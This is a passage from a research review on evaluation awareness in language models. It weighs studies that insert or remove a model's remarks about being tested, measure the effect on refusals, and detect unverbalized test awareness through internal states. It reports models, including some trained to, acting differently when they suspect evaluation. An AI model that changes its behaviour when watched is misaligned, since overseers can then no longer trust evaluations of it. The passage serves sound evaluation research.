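Remarks at the very start had more influence. On political questions, they made noncommittal answers 11.3 points more common (ω = 0.27), while later remarks had almost no effect (ω = 0.01). The researchers infer that models settle on an answer early and mention testing afterwards. Another possibility is that a stock sentence can't outweigh the reasoning already there.

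Pooling the models' results also hides some large shifts. GPT-OSS-120B's political answers moved 26.1 points to the left, while other models became more noncommittal. Most of the small overall shift on safety came from Qwen3-32B.

### Different kinds of remark

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of the 55 harmful requests in the Fortress collection that led to the most remarks about being evaluated. Some remarks were about a test of what the model can do, such as follow strict formatting, and others were about a test of what it is willing to do, such as "testing my boundaries". The model refused in 34.7% of responses without a remark, 42.6% of those with a remark about ability and 79.8% of those with a remark about willingness. Within the same prompts, the gap in refusal rate between the two kinds of remark averaged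 32 percentage points.

To test whether the wording causes this, they took one trace without a remark for each of 52 prompts, cut it at a random sentence, inserted a remark and sampled 50 continuations. Every remark began "Wait, the user might be testing" and had one of twelve endings. The table shows six of them.

| Ending of the inserted remark | Responses that refused |
|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | 48.8% |
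| "my abilities" | 55.0% |
| "me" | 58.7% |
| "my boundaries" | 60.4% |
| "if I'll generate harmful content" | 68.5% |
| "my ability to refuse" | 70.7% |

Compared with the general ending "me", ten of the eleven specific endings moved refusals in the expected direction. The exception, "if I can generate such content", is about ability and was expected to lower refusals, but it raised them by 2.9 points. A repeat with OLMo-3-32B-Think showed the same general pattern.

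The 21.9-point difference between the first and last rows falls to 4.6 points without the 21 prompts that contributed most. The last ending also explicitly mentions refusal and is rare in the model's own writing. "Ability to refuse" appeared only five times in the completions about testing that Zhuang and Aranguri searched, compared with 500 times for "my boundaries".

Because only the ending changes, the experiment is good evidence that the kind of remark matters, but it is weaker evidence that mentioning a test matters at all. Of the 52 original traces, 42.3% ended in refusal, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the lowest rate in the table may not differ from the rate for unedited reasoning. "Wait" can also make a model reconsider no matter what follows it, and the experiment had no version that paired "Wait" with an unrelated sentence.

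### Removing a remark

Aranguri and Bloom sampled continuations of Kimi K2.5's reasoning on Fortress from just before and just after a remark about being evaluated. Both sets of continuations are on-policy. They concluded that the remark itself makes refusal more likely.

When Zhuang and Aranguri tried this with Qwen3-32B, about 66% of the continuations generated from the point before the remark contained a new remark, and more than half of those had it in the first sentence. The result therefore depends on which continuations are included. The table gives refusal rates, with the rates for all continuations calculated from Zhuang and Aranguri's counts.

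| Original remark | All continuations: remark kept | All continuations: remark cut | No later remark: remark kept | No later remark: remark cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About ability | 45.5% | 45.7% | 44.9% | 32.9% |
| About willingness | 74.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 67.2% |

Across all continuations, cutting the remark about being evaluated changes refusals by about one point or less. Among only the continuations with no later remark of this kind, cutting it seems to lower refusals by 12 points for ability and 8 for willingness. As with other ideas that keep returning, the first comparison can hide the idea's influence, while the difference in the second can come from selecting continuations rather than from cutting the remark.

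Zhuang and Aranguri draw no causal conclusion from either comparison. Their own estimates for the second are only 0.8 and 3.9 points. Differences between prompts may explain the gap, because the pooled rates give more weight to prompts where the remark is easy to remove.

In the eight-model study, the researchers cut each trace before the first remark about being evaluated and resampled up to 20 times until the model finished without one. For comparison, they resampled from just after the remark. The shifts were again small, with ω at most 0.12. If selecting continuations without remarks has the same effect it seems to have in Qwen3-32B, it should have made the remarks look more influential, so the small shifts are more convincing evidence that the remarks have little influence.

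But the researchers often reached the limit of 20 attempts. If a remark returns half the time, all 20 attempts fail in about one case in a million, but if it returns 95% of the time, they all fail in 36% of cases. The comparison needs a trace without remarks for each prompt, so it leaves out many of the prompts where the model is most inclined to mention testing. An effect confined to those prompts would not show up in the result.

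### What remains after the words are gone

A model can also act on a suspicion that it doesn't write down. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Montoya, Haskins and Adams, ICML 2026 workshop) studies models trained to behave differently in tests. These models add Python type hints (notes about the kind of data the code expects) more often in tests than in ordinary use.

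The researchers resampled the reasoning until no detected remarks about evaluation remained. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65.3 points more often. Given one test response and one ordinary response, simple classifiers using the models' internal states could still pick out the test response 81% of the time for Nemotron and 71% for Qwen3.5, compared with 50% by chance.

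UK AISI ran a similar experiment on a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, with prompts that stated outright whether it was in a test. The model used type hints about 70% of the time in tests and 12% otherwise, and nearly all of the extra type hints appeared alongside remarks about testing. When the researcher resampled responses until the remarks were gone, about half still contained type hints, which suggests that the remarks cause less of the difference than the traces alone might imply.

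UK AISI describes three routes from the prompt to the behaviour. The model can write that it is in a test and act on that. It can write something else because of the test situation, such as a reference to professional coding standards. The prompt can also affect the code without any written reasoning. Removing the remark blocks only the first route.

In tests, the model used type hints about 25% of the time when it had to answer without reasoning. UK AISI estimates that the overall rate after resampling is about 40%, so reasoning that never mentions a test seems to add about 15 percentage points. These figures are rough because the experiment was quick and the results changed considerably with the wording of the prompts. Both experiments used models with an artificial habit, so they show that the behaviour can continue after the remarks are removed, but they don't measure how often this happens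 in ordinary models.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from an ordinary model, QwQ-32B. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between remarks about testing and other sentences, and held those neurons at the average activity they showed in other sentences. The remarks almost disappeared, and the model refused less often. Losing the written remarks accounted for only 4 to 10% of the drop in refusals, and the margins of error include zero.

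When Feng and colleagues changed 30,000 neurons, refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4% even on questions where the model wrote no remark with or without the change. Changing the same number of random neurons lowered refusals only to 54.5%. About half of the overall fall came from the neurons' direct effect on an internal direction that promotes refusal. In this model, many of the neurons that contribute to the remarks also promote refusal directly, so remarks and refusals can occur together without one causing the other.

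Responses without a remark are a poor guide to how a model behaves without evaluation awareness. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri calculated how likely Kimi K2.5 was to write "The user might be testing" at each sentence boundary. Whether a response contained a remark explained only 0.4% of the variation in its highest probability, while whether the prompt led to a remark in any of 100 attempts explained 24.9%. Responses with and without a remark had similar probabilities throughout, so the prompt seems to create a tendency to make the remark, and whether the remark appears seems to be partly chance.

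*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also found little connection between internal signals and remarks about being evaluated. The correlation stayed below 0.19 across six open-weight models. But remarks were so rare in the data that even a good internal measure might have correlated weakly with them.

### Why the results differ

The studies of ordinary models differ in almost every aspect of the edit:

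| Study and edit | New text | Original trace kept | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, adding | Fixed passage | None | Unedited reasoning | Safe responses up 33 points |
| Eight models, adding | Stock sentences | None or the first third | Unrelated sentence | ω at most 0.06 after a third |
| Zhuang and Aranguri, adding | Mostly phrases the model uses | Up to a random sentence | General remark about testing | Refusals 10 points lower to 12 higher |
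| Aranguri and Bloom, removing | Sampled | Up to the remark | Remark kept | Fewer refusals |
| Zhuang and Aranguri, removing | Sampled | Up to the remark | Remark kept | About one point or less overall |
| Eight models, removing | Sampled until no remark remains | Up to the remark | Remark kept | ω at most 0.12 |

The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the disagreement. Because the eight-model study used no jailbreaks, its models rarely gave harmful answers, and a remark could hardly make them safer. If a remark halves the share of harmful answers, the share falls by 2 percentage points from 4%, but by 30 points from 60%. Fan and colleagues used jailbreaks that worked on QwQ-32B 91% of the time, and Zhuang and Aranguri chose the requests that produced the most remarks.

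Whether the new text was handwritten or sampled explains less of the difference between results. Handwritten text had both the largest effect and some of the smallest, and resampling has led to opposite conclusions about Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B. No study inserted handwritten and sampled remarks at the same positions, so none directly measured how much the source matters. A model that notices it didn't write an insertion might also take it as a sign of a test, although open-weight models seldom seem to notice.

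Comparing naturally occurring traces measures something different from editing them, because a trace with a remark also contains whatever led to it. In the eight-model study, such comparisons showed shifts with ω up to 0.31, mostly on safety, larger than the shifts from removing remarks. Even this may be an underestimate, because the researchers took the majority answer among the responses with a remark and among those without, so a rise in refusals from 60% to 90% would usually leave the result unchanged.

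### What a sound comparison would report

A study that removes remarks should report its acceptance rate, the share of samples without a remark. For Zhuang and Aranguri's continuations, this was 39% for remarks about ability and 31% for remarks about willingness, which corresponds to divergences of 0.9 and 1.2 nats. Even this fairly mild selection turned almost no difference into apparent effects of 12 and 8 points. Reporting results for all samples alongside those for the accepted ones would let readers see the change. Studies should also report how many prompts had no accepted sample.

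A study that adds remarks should report their surprisal at the point of insertion. Aranguri's method computes this without sampling, but only for one wording, and only 13.3% of the remarks on Fortress started with "The user might be testing". The study should therefore also sample next sentences and report how many mention testing in any wording.

How much of the trace is kept matters because the text before a remark can contain the reasoning that led to it. UK AISI found slightly more type hints when it kept that text than when it resampled the whole response, though the difference was within the margin of error. Keeping less of the trace removes more of that reasoning, but it also changes more text that has nothing to do with testing.

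The remaining requirement is a matched control edit, in which the experimenter makes the same kind of edit with an unrelated sentence. The eight-model study's unrelated insertions are a good example. For removals, the same study compared resampling from before the remark with resampling from after it. This comparison controls for the effect of rewriting the ending, but not for the effect of discarding every sample in which an idea returns. A better control would apply the same rejection rule to an equally persistent sentence of similar length and position, such as "Let me reread the request".

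The effect of the remark is then the difference between two changes:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{refusals}_{\text{remark cut}}-\text{refusals}_{\text{remark kept}})-(\text{refusals}_{\text{control cut}}-\text{refusals}_{\text{control kept}})$$

If cutting the remark lowers refusals from 60% to 48%, and cutting the control sentence lowers them from 60% to 55%, the remark accounts for 7 of the 12 points. Measuring this with a 5-point margin of error takes about 1,500 independent rollouts in each of the four conditions. Spreading the rollouts over many prompts makes it less likely that a few unusual requests produce the result.
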